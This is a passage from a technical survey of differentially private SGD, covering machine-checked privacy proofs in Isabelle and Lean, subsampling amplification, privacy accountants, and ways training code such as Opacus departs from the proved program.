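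Adding noise to the final model could hide such small differences, but a bound on the average distance is not enough to decide how much noise to add. SGD may happen to pick the differing example many times, which leaves the models much further apart than average. Near and colleagues checked an algorithm by Wu and colleagues that avoids this problem by going through the data in fixed batches, using every example exactly once per pass. For $k$ passes with batches of $b$ examples, Duet gives the whole training process a sensitivity of $k/b$, and the algorithm adds noise only once, at the end. Wu and colleagues designed it for convex losses, which neural networks do not have, whereas DP-SGD does not require convexity.

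## Machine-checked privacy of noisy stochastic gradient descent

A privacy proof for DP-SGD has five parts: the sensitivity bound from clipping, the Rényi divergence of Gaussian noise, the privacy gained from random sampling, composition over $T$ steps, and conversion from RDP to $(\varepsilon,\delta)$. The sensitivity is $C$ under add/remove adjacency but $2C$ under replace-one.

Sampling has the largest effect on the privacy loss. With $C=1$, $\sigma=4$ and $\alpha=2$, a thousand steps on the full dataset have a total Rényi privacy loss of 62.5 under add/remove adjacency. If each step uses a random 1% of the examples, the total falls to about 0.0065.

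Fuzzi and Duet automate parts of this argument, but Fuzzi's totals are loose and Duet assumes without proof that its noise mechanisms are correct. The formalization that Sato released in October 2026 covers all five parts in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Its program closely resembles DP-SGD but adds noise in a different place, which changes what the theorem means.

### Relational logics for Rényi divergence

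In an approximate lifting, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit the distance between the two witness distributions. A logic for RDP has to measure that distance in another way. Barthe and Olmedo took a first step in 2013 with a logic for $f$-divergences, which have the form

$$\Delta^f(\mu_1,\mu_2)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_2}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\mu_1(x)}{\mu_2(x)}\right)\right]$$

for a convex function $f$. Choosing $f(t)=\max(0,\,t-e^{\varepsilon})$ gives the $\varepsilon$-DP divergence. Choosing $f(t)=t^{\alpha}$ gives $e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha}$, so Rényi divergence is the logarithm of an $f$-divergence, divided by $\alpha-1$. It is not an $f$-divergence itself, and the 2013 logic could not express it. That logic also covered only discrete distributions, which rules out Gaussian noise.

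Sato, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Approximate Span Liftings*, worked out which properties a divergence needs before a relational logic can use it. The most important is composability. Suppose the first half of a program produces distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ in the two runs, and the second half continues from a value $x$ with $c_1(x)$ or $c_2(x)$. A divergence is composable if the final outputs are never further apart than

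$$\Delta(\mu_1,\mu_2)+\sup_x\Delta(c_1(x),c_2(x)).$$

This is the inequality behind the logic's sequence rule. Rényi divergence satisfies it for every fixed order $\alpha$. To see why, consider an observer who sees both $x$ and the final output. For that observer,

$$e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_2}\!\left[\left(\frac{\mu_1(x)}{\mu_2(x)}\right)^{\alpha}e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(c_1(x)\Vert c_2(x))}\right]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\rho_1}\,e^{(\alpha-1)\rho_2},$$

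where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ bound the divergence of each half. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and hiding $x$ can only reduce the divergence.

Continuous noise causes a separate problem for the sequence rule, which joins two couplings by picking a pair of witnesses for every pair of intermediate memories. With continuous distributions there are infinitely many pairs of memories, and an arbitrary choice of witnesses may be too irregular to integrate. Sato and colleagues solved this by making a well-behaved choice of witnesses part of the lifting. Their logic handles ordinary DP, RDP, zCDP and a truncated form of zCDP, with discrete or continuous noise. Sato and Katsumata later generalized the approach in *Divergences on Monads for Relational Program Logics* (2022), whose logic supports many kinds of divergence and computational effect, but not programs that may run forever.

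### How a coupling proves the benefit of sampling

Suppose two datasets are identical except that the first contains an extra record $v$, and the run on each dataset forms a batch by Poisson subsampling at rate $q$. The proof couples the two runs by using the same coin flip for each record the datasets share. With probability $1-q$, the first run leaves $v$ out and the batches are identical. Otherwise, the batches differ only in $v$.

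Let $\mu_0$ be the output distribution when $v$ is not in the batch, and $\mu_1$ the distribution when it is. The run without $v$ has distribution $\mu_0$, and the run with $v$ has distribution $(1-q)\mu_0+q\mu_1$. If the computation on the batch is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP, then for any event $E$,

$$(1-q)\mu_0(E)+q\mu_1(E)\;\le\;(1-q)\mu_0(E)+q\bigl(e^{\varepsilon}\mu_0(E)+\delta\bigr)=\bigl(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\bigr)\mu_0(E)+q\delta .$$

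A similar calculation works in the other direction. The sampled computation is therefore private with

$$\varepsilon'=\ln\bigl(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\bigr),\qquad \delta'=q\delta .$$

At $q=0.01$, a computation with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ becomes one with $\varepsilon'\approx0.017$ and $\delta'=10^{-7}$.

Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, generalized this kind of argument into a method. They start from the maximal coupling, which makes the two batches identical as often as possible, and derive bounds for several ways of sampling. They also show that the formula above is the best possible for Poisson subsampling if one knows only the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of the computation on the batch.

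The stronger privacy bound uses the fact that an output from a batch with $v$ could also have come from a batch without it. Their analysis explains why a more obvious argument, which compares the two runs separately for each outcome of the coin and then averages, gives a weaker bound. The runs are identical if $v$ is out, and as far apart as they would be without sampling if it is in. For the DP divergence, averaging these cases reduces $\delta$ but leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged, because it treats the observer as if they knew whether the batch included $v$.

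Balle and colleagues also found that Poisson subsampling suits add/remove adjacency much better than replace-one adjacency. Under replace-one, the method gives simple bounds for fixed-size batches but a cumbersome bound for Poisson subsampling. Sato's theorem covers Poisson subsampling under replace-one adjacency, and its proof uses the simpler averaging argument.

### The program Sato verified

With some notation simplified, the program is:

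```
repeat T times:
    batch ← each record of the dataset, independently with probability q
    for each x in batch:
        g ← gradient of the loss on x at the current θ
        if g is longer than C, shrink it to length C
        z ← g + Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate
        θ ← θ − η·z
return θ
```

The definition leaves the gradient function open, so the theorem applies to any model and loss that meet a mild technical condition.

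The proof begins with a single pass through the inner loop. Two clipped gradients are at most $2C$ apart, so if the two runs process different records from the same $\theta$, the Gaussian formula bounds the divergence by

$$\frac{\alpha(2C)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2\alpha C^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Poisson subsampling decides on each record independently. The program could therefore go through the dataset one record at a time, randomly decide whether to select each record, and update $\theta$ when it does. Sato proves that processing a list this way is the same as processing its first part and then the rest. Two adjacent datasets have a common beginning, one differing record and a common end. The two runs have the same distribution up to the differing record, and everything after it is post-processing, so only the step that handles that record contributes to the privacy loss.

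During that turn, both runs do nothing with probability $1-q$, and with probability $q$ they make updates whose divergence is at most $2\alpha C^2/\sigma^2$. Sato's subsampling rule says that if $\mu$ is the shared distribution and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the two that differ, then

$$D_\alpha\bigl((1-q)\mu+q\nu_1\,\Vert\,(1-q)\mu+q\nu_2\bigr)\le\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\Bigl(1-q+q\,e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(\nu_1\Vert\nu_2)}\Bigr).$$

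This is the averaging argument again, applied to $e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha}$. The composition theorem then multiplies the cost of one step by $T$, which gives the main result. The program is $(\alpha,\rho)$-RDP with

$$\rho=\frac{T}{\alpha-1}\ln\Bigl(1-q+q\,e^{2\alpha(\alpha-1)C^2/\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

The definition and proof of this algorithm take up about 700 lines of an 18,043-line development, and Poisson subsampling another 400. The largest part, 8,178 lines, covers $f$-divergences, which Sato needed to prove that Rényi divergence is composable for continuous distributions. The proof, adapted from *Approximate Span Liftings*, divides the possible outputs into finitely many pieces, proves the inequality for the pieces, and shows that finer and finer divisions approach the continuous case. The development therefore draws on earlier work on relational logics, but it contains no such logic,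 and its proofs work directly with distributions.

### A thousand steps

With $q=0.01$, $C=1$, $\sigma=4$, $\alpha=2$ and $T=1{,}000$, one update has a divergence of at most $2\cdot2\cdot1/16=0.25$. Sampling reduces this bound to $\ln(0.99+0.01\,e^{0.25})\approx0.00284$ per step, which adds up to about 2.84 over 1,000 steps.

For standard DP-SGD under add/remove adjacency, the total at $\alpha=2$ is

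$$T\ln\bigl(1+q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)\bigr)=1000\,\ln\bigl(1+0.0001\cdot0.0645\bigr)\approx0.0065 .$$

The two totals differ by a factor of about 440, but they use different definitions of adjacency. According to *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024), the worst case for standard DP-SGD under replace-one adjacency occurs when the old record pushes the sum in one direction and the new record pushes it equally far in the opposite direction. With these settings, that case gives a total of about 0.025. The difference in adjacency therefore accounts for a factor of about 4, leaving a factor of more than 100.

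The table converts each total to an $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. It uses Mironov's conversion rule, with the best order for each row.

| Guarantee | Adjacency | $\rho$ at $\alpha=2$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato's theorem | replace-one | 2.84 | 11.2 |
| Standard DP-SGD | replace-one | 0.025 | about 0.8 |
| Standard DP-SGD | add/remove | 0.0065 | 0.40 |

Sato also proves a theorem giving values of $\sigma$, $C$ and $T$ that are sufficient for a chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It replaces the logarithm in the RDP bound with a simpler expression that is never smaller, which makes it even looser. For this example it certifies only $\varepsilon\approx19.4$. A user would do better to apply one of Sato's three separately proved conversion rules to the RDP theorem. Sato calls the evaluation "rough" and sees a lot of room for improvement.

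### One noise draw per batch or one per example

Most of the remaining gap comes from how the bounds depend on $q$. Sato's bound is roughly proportional to $q$, while the standard bound is roughly proportional to $q^2$. At $q=0.01$, this difference accounts for a factor of 100.

Abadi and colleagues published the lemma behind the $q^2$ rate in 2016. For small $q$ and suitable orders, it bounds the privacy loss of a step with $C=1$ by at most about $q^2\alpha/((1-q)\sigma^2)$. Sato tried to formalize the lemma but could not prove it in the form stated in the 2026 paper, and found a counterexample.

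Suppose the dataset contains a single record, and look at the total that one step adds up. With probability $1-q$ the batch is empty and the total is exactly 0. Otherwise, the total is a clipped gradient plus Gaussian noise. If the gradients of two possible records are 1 apart, the divergence between the two datasets is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\Bigl(1-q+q\,e^{\alpha(\alpha-1)/(2\sigma^2)}\Bigr)\;\ge\;\frac{q\alpha}{2\sigma^2}.$$

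The draft has $\alpha/\sigma^2$ where its own formula for Gaussians gives $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$, but the divergence is proportional to $q$ either way. With $q=0.01$, $\sigma=4$ and $\alpha=2$, the divergence is about 0.00064, about 50 times the lemma's main term.

The problem is worse under add/remove adjacency. An empty dataset always gives exactly 0, while a dataset with one record gives a nonzero value with probability $q$. The Rényi divergence is therefore infinite, and no $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee with $\delta<q$ can hold.

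Both examples depend on adding no noise to the empty batch. The observer can tell whether the batch was empty by checking whether the total is exactly 0, and therefore knows whether the step used the record, as assumed in the averaging argument.

DP-SGD as Abadi and colleagues wrote it adds up the clipped gradients and then draws noise once for the whole batch, even if the batch is empty. For an empty dataset the noisy total has the distribution $N(0,\sigma^2)$. For a dataset with one record whose gradient is 1, it is a mixture of $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and $N(1,\sigma^2)$ with weights $1-q$ and $q$. Let $r$ be the density of $N(1,\sigma^2)$ divided by that of $N(0,\sigma^2)$. The mixture's density divided by that of $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is $1+q(r-1)$, and at $\alpha=2$ the quantity inside the logarithm is

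$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1+q(r-1))^2\bigr]=1+2q\,\mathbb{E}[r-1]+q^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-1)^2\bigr]=1+q^2\bigl(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\bigr),$$

where the expectations are over $N(0,\sigma^2)$. The term proportional to $q$ disappears because the average of $r$ is 1. Sato points out that this cancellation requires the two Gaussians to have the same variance. In the formalized program they don't, because each sampled record brings its own noise.

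The counterexample, which Sato describes as revealing a technical gap in a well-known lemma, does not apply to the original algorithm. Sato's version of the lemma is about a mechanism that draws separate noise for each sampled record. The formalized program also updates $\theta$ after every example, so it computes later gradients in a batch at parameters that earlier ones have already changed. With $C=1$ and a batch of 600 examples, its total noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{600}\,\sigma$, about 24 times that of standard DP-SGD. The proof does not count the noise added for other examples towards privacy, so the program is probably far more private on large datasets than the theorem guarantees.

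The total of 2.84 does hold for standard DP-SGD under replace-one adjacency. The two noisy sums are Gaussians with centres at most $2C$ apart if the differing record is in the batch, and they have the same distribution if it isn't. The averaging argument then gives the same formula. Sato has checked the main ingredients of this proof, but the theorem in Isabelle is about the other program. Moving the noise draw outside the inner loop would bring that program closer to DP-SGD and remove the need to compare Gaussians with different variances, a problem Sato leaves to future work.

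Isabelle guarantees that the theorem follows from the definitions, so a reader can skip thousands of lines of proof. It doesn't check whether a definition named "SGD" describes the algorithm that people call DP-SGD. Someone has to check that by comparing a few dozen lines of formal definitions with the algorithm. The paper's pseudocode is not a reliable substitute for those lines. For example, clipping in the pseudocode rescales every gradient to length $C$, even a short one, while the formal definition used in the theorem shrinks only gradients longer than $C$.

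### What privacy accountants still rest on

People who train private models get $\varepsilon$ from a privacy accountant, a program that computes it from settings such as $q$, $\sigma$, $T$ and $\delta$. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) distinguishes two kinds, and the training libraries Opacus and JAX-Privacy offer both. A Rényi accountant tracks the divergence at chosen orders. A "lossless" accountant tracks the smallest possible $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, so it loses nothing in the final conversion.

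Lossless and Rényi accountants both begin with a dominating pair, two distributions that are at least as far apart as the outputs of one step on any adjacent datasets. Researchers have generally considered lossless accountants tighter, and they are when both kinds use the same pair. Bok shows that the two kinds can use different pairs for fixed-size batches under replace-one adjacency. A lossless accountant needs a pair that is the worst case for every $\varepsilon$ at once and has to build it from two different comparisons, while a Rényi accountant needs the worst case at only one order. Bok's new Rényi bound gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ than the lossless accountants for some training settings, but not all.

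Bok's proofs are on paper. The new bound is the maximum of a function, and software usually has to find that maximum numerically. If the software misses the true maximum, it reports an $\varepsilon$ that is too small. Choosing the order $\alpha$ is less risky, because an RDP bound at any order gives a valid guarantee and a poor choice only makes $\varepsilon$ larger.

New ways of forming batches also depend on numerical work. With $q=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, Poisson subsampling uses an example ten times on average, but uses about one example in 300 at least twenty times. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) study a scheme that uses every example in exactly $k$ of the $T$ steps, chosen at random. They prove that it is the best of a broad family of schemes when the noise is very small or very large. In their tests of more than 60 realistic configurations, it needed up to 9.6%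 less noise than Poisson subsampling for the same privacy guarantee.

The exact $\varepsilon$ for this scheme is too hard to compute because there are so many possible sets of $k$ steps. Dong and Özgür instead simulate training outputs and estimate $\delta$ from the probability ratios. The estimate is random, so it isn't a guarantee by itself. They therefore use an existing procedure that treats the simulation as a pass-or-fail test, with the chance of a wrong pass included in $\delta$.

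van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, take the opposite approach and derive explicit formulas for a scheme that uses each example once per pass through the data. Anyone can evaluate these formulas without an accountant, but they are conservative. For one pass at $\varepsilon=0$, with many batches and noise multipliers between 0.75 and 2, even the sharper version overstates $\delta$ by a factor of about 11 to 20. Van Dijk and Ertan also note that most deployed code shuffles the data, which is different again from the schemes that these analyses cover.

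Other machine-checked work covers different parts of differential privacy. SampCert, a library for the proof assistant Lean, formalizes DP and RDP for discrete distributions, including discrete Gaussian noise. *Machine-Checked Finite Differential Privacy in Lean* covers only pure DP ($\delta = 0$) with finitely many outputs. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) includes Lean proofs that two new algorithms for answering many queries are private and accurate. Those algorithms satisfy pure DP, which rules out Gaussian noise.

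| Part of the argument | Checked by a proof assistant | Still on paper or in numerical code |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and Gaussian noise | Sensitivity of $2C$; RDP of the Gaussian mechanism | Worst-case pairs for whole training steps |
| Sampling | Bound roughly proportional to $q$ | The $q^2$ rate; fixed-size and balanced batches |
| Composition | Adding RDP costs at a fixed order | Combining complete privacy curves |
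| Conversion | Three rules from RDP to $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ | Evaluating the formulas and choosing an order |

No newer machine-checked proof of DP-SGD appears to have been published by early December 2026. The $\varepsilon$ of 0.40 that an accountant could report for standard DP-SGD with the example's settings therefore still depends on a pen-and-paper proof of the $q^2$ rate and on the accountant's code.

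## Where training code departs from the proved program

A privacy accountant would report the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.40 for the thousand-step example even if the training code did not follow DP-SGD.

Each step of the coupling proof is an assertion about two runs that the code must satisfy. Under add/remove adjacency, both runs use the same settings. At every step, each run decides independently for each record whether to include it, and the two runs use the same coin flips for the records they share. Their sums of clipped gradients differ by at most $C$, and the noise is exactly Gaussian. Once the noisy sums are equal, everything the program computes from them is equal too. Any one of these assertions can fail in code while the rest hold.

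### Testing code with two runs

Some of these assertions are easy to test. Cebere and colleagues built Re:cord-play, a tool for Python libraries that runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every noise mechanism. It then runs the code on an adjacent dataset with the same random number generator state, but makes each mechanism return the recorded output. The two runs then agree on every noisy value, as they do in a coupling proof after the Laplace rule. The tool reports an error if the inputs to a mechanism are further apart than the declared sensitivity, if the runs call different mechanisms, or if a value the programmer marked as public differs between them.

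Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. SmartNoise's code for private covariance matrices, which its logistic regression uses, made a sanitized copy of the data but computed with the original, so one outlier could move the result arbitrarily far. Diffprivlib's logistic regression read the list of possible labels from the training data, which reveals whether a rare label occurs.

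Many libraries also mishandled infinite values and NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. Comparisons with NaN are usually false, so a test for whether a gradient is longer than $C$ lets a NaN gradient through unclipped. The sum is then NaN however much noise is added, so the noise can't hide that gradient's presence.

An error from the tool points to a concrete fault in the code, but a pass is much weaker evidence because it covers only the datasets and execution paths that someone tried.

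### Dividing by the size of the dataset

DP-SGD divides each noisy sum by $L$, the expected batch size. The division is post-processing as long as $L\langle1\rangle=L\langle2\rangle$. But a programmer may well compute $L$ as $qN$, where $N$ is the number of records in the dataset. Under add/remove adjacency, one run has $N$ records and the other has $N+1$, so the runs divide by different numbers.

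Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, analyse what this does to privacy. Dividing by a larger number shrinks the noise along with the gradients, so the noise scales in the two runs differ by a factor of $1+1/N$. Nobody could detect that in a single number. But a model with $n$ parameters has $n$ noise draws per step, all with the same scale, and the evidence adds up. On average, the logarithm of the density ratio between the two runs is about

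$$n\left[\ln\Bigl(1+\frac1N\Bigr)+\frac{1}{2(1+1/N)^2}-\frac12\right]\approx\frac{n}{N^2}.$$

With $N=1{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, that is 1 for every step.

An observer can exploit this by measuring only the length of the update. With $q=0.01$ and $\sigma=4$, the noise vector is about $4{,}000C$ long, while the ten or so gradients in a batch add up to about $10C$ at most. After the division, the update is about $400.0C$ long with 1,000 records and $399.6C$ long with 1,001, and it varies randomly by about $0.28C$. An observer who puts the cutoff halfway between these lengths guesses wrong 24% of the time, whereas the standard analysis implies that an observer with equal error rates should be wrong at least 49.95% of the time. Averaging the lengths of 25 updates reduces the error rate to about 1 in 5,000.

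Raising $\sigma$ does not help, because it scales the noise in both runs by the same factor. More data helps a great deal. For a model with a billion parameters and a million training examples, $n/N^2$ is only 0.001 per step, although this adds up to 1 over a thousand steps.

This leak reveals only the number of records. It still breaks an add/remove guarantee, because an observer who knows all the other records can tell from the count whether the remaining one is present. A company that has published the exact size of its training set has already disclosed this number.

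### Theory, audits and Opacus

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $N$, the guarantee they can derive for dividing by $qN$ vanishes as $n$ grows. Their bound is exact when $q=1$. For smaller $q$ it assumes an observer who also knows which of the shared records are in each batch, so it may overstate the leak. They also study code that divides by the actual size of each batch. That divisor changes only when the batch includes the extra record, which happens with probability $q$, so the damage per step is limited when $q$ is small.

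Wang and colleagues then audited single training steps of four published methods: DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage. The adjacent datasets had four and five images, and the models had about 26,000 to 1.5 million parameters. All four methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows, which is unsurprising with so few images because the noise scales for the two datasets differ by a factor of 1.25. For three of the methods, the team audited its own reimplementations, which used a version of the training library Opacus that matched the papers' descriptions.

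The audits take too much computation to run on large datasets, so for 60,000 images Wang and colleagues instead calculated limits on the guarantee they could prove. That guarantee was noticeably weaker than claimed for the three methods that divide by $qN$, but the calculated limit stayed close to the claim for DPSUR, which divides by the actual batch size.

Opacus, which Meta maintains, has changed its divisor between versions. By default, versions 0.12 and 0.13 divided by the actual batch size, and versions 0.14 and 0.15 divided by $qN$. Versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 divide by $qN$ rounded down to a whole number. (The paper's introduction says this last change came in version 1.5, but its table and audits show it in 1.0.) In Opacus' *Releases*, the list of changes for version 1.6.0 (May 2026) does not mention the divisor.

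Rounding down makes the leak rarer but larger. Adding a record usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, and the standard guarantee then holds. But with $q=0.005$, going from 140,199 records to 140,200 raises the divisor from 700 to 701. The noise scales differ by a factor of $1+1/700$, and for a model with 1.5 million parameters the evidence is about 3 per step. Only one dataset size in 200 lies on such a boundary, but a differential privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair of adjacent datasets.

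In an earlier audit of Opacus on small datasets, Cebere and colleagues measured an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.5 where its accountant reported about 1.2. They found the accountant accurate for large datasets. Wang and colleagues disagree, but the earlier audit used low-dimensional outputs, for which the formula also predicts little leakage.

### A fixed divisor, or a different guarantee

The simplest remedy is to choose $L$ in advance as a public constant. Van Dijk and Ertan note that dividing by such a constant is post-processing. *InvisibleInk* (2025), discussing a private text generator by Amin and colleagues, explains that a rough guess is enough. A bad guess can make the output less useful but not less private. The generator's code nevertheless used the actual batch size, which its add/remove theorem does not cover.

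Both $L$ and the sampling rate $q$ have to be constants. Abadi and colleagues set $q=L/N$, so code that fixes $L$ and computes $q$ from $N$ will sample at different rates in the two runs. Opacus users can also remove the division by having the library sum the gradients instead of averaging them, and choose a smaller step size to compensate.

Fuzzi's type checker would have caught this error. It gives the length of the dataset a sensitivity of 1, so dividing by the length leaves the weights with infinite sensitivity. The logistic regression in Fuzzi divides by a noisy size instead.

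Another option is to change the adjacency. Under replace-one, both datasets have $N$ records, so $qN$ is the same in both runs. However, the sensitivity rises to $2C$, which in the earlier example meant an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.8 instead of 0.40. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero-out" adjacency, in which a blank record with a gradient of zero replaces the person's record. This keeps $N$ fixed and the sensitivity at $C$, and with Poisson subsampling it has the same privacy analysis as add/remove. Both replace-one and zero-out treat the number of records as public.

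### Shuffled batches

Poisson subsampling includes or excludes each record independently at every step. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset once per pass and cuts it into batches of equal size. A record missing from every earlier batch in a pass must be in the last one, so the steps are no longer independent, and the usual composition argument for sampled steps fails. Many developers still report the $\varepsilon$ for Poisson subsampling. Re:cord-play is unlikely to catch this mismatch, because each step clips and adds noise correctly.

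The difference can be large. Consider one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with $C=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. For Poisson subsampling, RDP gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.6. Suppose instead that the code shuffles, the model has a single parameter, and every record except one special record has a gradient of $-1$. The gradients in an ordinary batch of $b$ records then sum to $-b$. The special record's batch has only $b-1$ ordinary records, so its gradients sum to $-b+2$ if the special record is present with a gradient of $1$, and to $-b+1$ if a blank takes its place.

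An observer who sees all the noisy sums can check whether any exceeds $-b$ by more than 2.8. This happens about 5.5% of the time if the record is present and about 0.027% of the time if it is blank. For the guarantee to hold at $\varepsilon=4.6$, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.027 instead of $10^{-6}$. The same test with a higher cutoff shows that the true $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-6}$ is at least 11.0. That is also the $\varepsilon$ for going through the data in a fixed order, so shuffling adds essentially no privacy.

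With Poisson subsampling, the special record does not displace another one, so it raises a batch's sum by only 1. Noise alone raises the sum by at least that much in more than 200 of the 10,000 batches, which makes the record harder to detect.

Chua and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of noise levels for 10,000 steps and $\delta=10^{-6}$. When $\sigma$ was small, shuffling gave much weaker privacy than Poisson subsampling. They also note that add/remove adjacency does not make sense for this kind of shuffling, because adding one record means the dataset no longer divides into equal batches.

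Developers avoid Poisson subsampling because fetching random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow, and because deep learning systems handle batches of varying size poorly. Chua and colleagues offer two solutions. One prepares Poisson batches in advance on many machines and truncates any that exceed a maximum size, which barely changes the privacy guarantee. The other, called balls-and-bins, puts each record in one randomly chosen batch per pass over the data. Their code for it is similar to code for shuffling, and the models are about as accurate. In practical settings, it gives privacy similar to or better than Poisson subsampling, although they have to estimate $\varepsilon$ by simulation. Dong and Özgür study an extension of balls-and-bins in which each record takes part in $k$ steps.

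Code that uses Poisson subsampling can still go wrong when the batches are too large for memory. In ordinary training, programmers handle this by adding up gradients from several small batches before updating the model. But two small Poisson batches are not equivalent to one large one, because the same record can be in both and change the total by $2C$. Opacus' *intro to advanced features* explains that the library therefore forbids this accumulation with Poisson batches.

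### Noise with gaps

In the proofs, Gaussian and Laplace noise can take any real value. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the possible values are further apart for larger numbers. Mironov showed in 2012 that this uneven spacing can reveal the true answer behind the noise.

Rounding can break differential privacy when a computer that keeps three significant digits adds Laplace noise to a count. If the true count is 0, the output equals the noise, which could be $-0.456$. If the true count is 1, that output would require noise of $-1.456$, which the computer cannot store. The nearest values it can store, $-1.46$ and $-1.45$, give outputs of $-0.46$ and $-0.45$, so an output of $-0.456$ rules out a count of 1. With noise of scale 1, a count of 0 produces an output that is impossible for a count of 1 about a third of the time,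 so no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the privacy definition unless $\delta$ is also about a third.

Real computers keep more digits, which makes the gaps smaller but does not close them. An observer needs the exact noisy value to exploit the gaps, so rounding it coarsely after adding the noise can help. In DP-SGD the observer sees the noise only through the parameters, which the computer rounds again at each step. That probably makes an attack harder, but the theorem still does not apply. Opacus 1.6.0 also supports low-precision training, which uses fewer digits and so has wider gaps.

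Discrete noise avoids the problem. If the true answer and the noise are both whole numbers, their sum is exact, and every whole number is a possible output on both datasets. Drawing such noise with exactly the right probabilities is difficult using only exact arithmetic, because those probabilities involve powers of $e$.

The trick is to build a coin that lands heads with probability $e^{-\gamma}$, for a fraction $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, from coins with simpler probabilities. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability $\gamma$, then one with probability $\gamma/2$, then $\gamma/3$, and so on until one lands tails. The chance that the first $k$ flips are all heads is $\gamma^k/k!$, so the first tails comes on an odd-numbered flip with probability

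$$1-\gamma+\frac{\gamma^2}{2!}-\frac{\gamma^3}{3!}+\dots=e^{-\gamma}.$$

The sampler generates discrete Laplace noise from coin flips that only require comparing random whole numbers. It then keeps each Laplace value with a probability chosen so that the kept values follow a Gaussian distribution.

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2025), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, verified samplers of this kind in SampCert, their Lean library of more than 12,000 lines. They prove that the discrete Laplace and Gaussian samplers produce every whole number with exactly the probability in the mathematical definition. They also prove that discrete Gaussian noise satisfies zCDP. The same development therefore covers both the privacy theorem and the code that draws the noise, which most earlier work treated separately.

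Amazon Web Services uses the samplers in its differential privacy products. The deployed code is automatically translated from the Lean programs and runs faster than an earlier implementation of the same discrete Gaussian algorithm. Users still have to trust the translator and the source of random bits.

SampCert does not include a verified DP-SGD. To use its Gaussian sampler for training, a programmer would have to round every clipped gradient to a grid before adding noise. For a model with $n$ parameters, rounding can lengthen a gradient by up to $\sqrt n/2$ grid steps, or 500 for a million parameters, so the sensitivity bound would have to include this increase.

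### Choosing the best of many runs

The privacy proof treats settings such as the step size and clipping limit as fixed, but people often train many models with different settings and release the most accurate one. That choice depends on the private data, so the $\varepsilon$ of the selected run does not account for the privacy loss from making it.

Suppose each run is $\varepsilon$-differentially private and produces either a good model or a bad one. A bad model has probability $p$ on one dataset and $e^{\varepsilon}p$ on an adjacent one. The best model from $k$ runs is bad only if every run produces a bad one, which has probability $p^k$ on the first dataset and $e^{k\varepsilon}p^k$ on the second. The privacy loss is then $k\varepsilon$, the same as for releasing all $k$ models.

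Liu and Talwar found a much cheaper method in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2019). After each run, the program stops with a fixed probability $\gamma$ and releases the best model so far. The expected number of runs is $1/\gamma$, but the total privacy loss is at most $3\varepsilon$ however small $\gamma$ is. To see why, let $p(y)$ be the probability that a single run produces model $y$, and let $b(y)$ be the probability that it produces a better one. If there are very many possible models, each with a small probability, the program releases $y$ with probability of about

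$$\frac{\gamma\,p(y)}{\bigl(\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,b(y)\bigr)^2}.$$

Between adjacent datasets, $p(y)$ and $b(y)$ each change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Squaring the denominator doubles its contribution to the exponent, so the total is $3\varepsilon$.

DP-SGD does not satisfy pure DP, so it needs a version of this result for RDP, which Papernot and Steinke proved in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2022). If a single run is $(\alpha,\rho(\alpha))$-RDP at every order and the expected number of runs is $m$, the selected model satisfies RDP at order $\alpha$ with

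$$\rho'(\alpha)=\rho(\alpha)+2\Bigl(1-\frac1\beta\Bigr)\rho(\beta)+\frac{2\ln m}{\beta}+\frac{\ln m}{\alpha-1}$$

for any $\beta\ge1$. Take training runs as private as the earlier example of a hundred Gaussian releases, each with $\varepsilon\approx2.5$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Choosing the best of an expected 100 runs raises $\varepsilon$ to about 5.7. Composing exactly 100 runs would give about 36.5.

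The score used to select the best run must also be private. Accuracy on public test data qualifies because computing it is post-processing, but if the score comes from private records, each run's privacy bound has to include it. The number of runs must be random, so these theorems don't cover a researcher who keeps training until the results look good. Tuning on public data avoids the additional privacy loss.

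### Checking the assertions

| Assumption about the two runs | Departure in code | Consequence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both divide by the same number | The divisor comes from the dataset or batch size | Noise scales differ; with $qN$, evidence grows as $n/N^2$ per step | Compare the divisor in two runs, or use a type checker |
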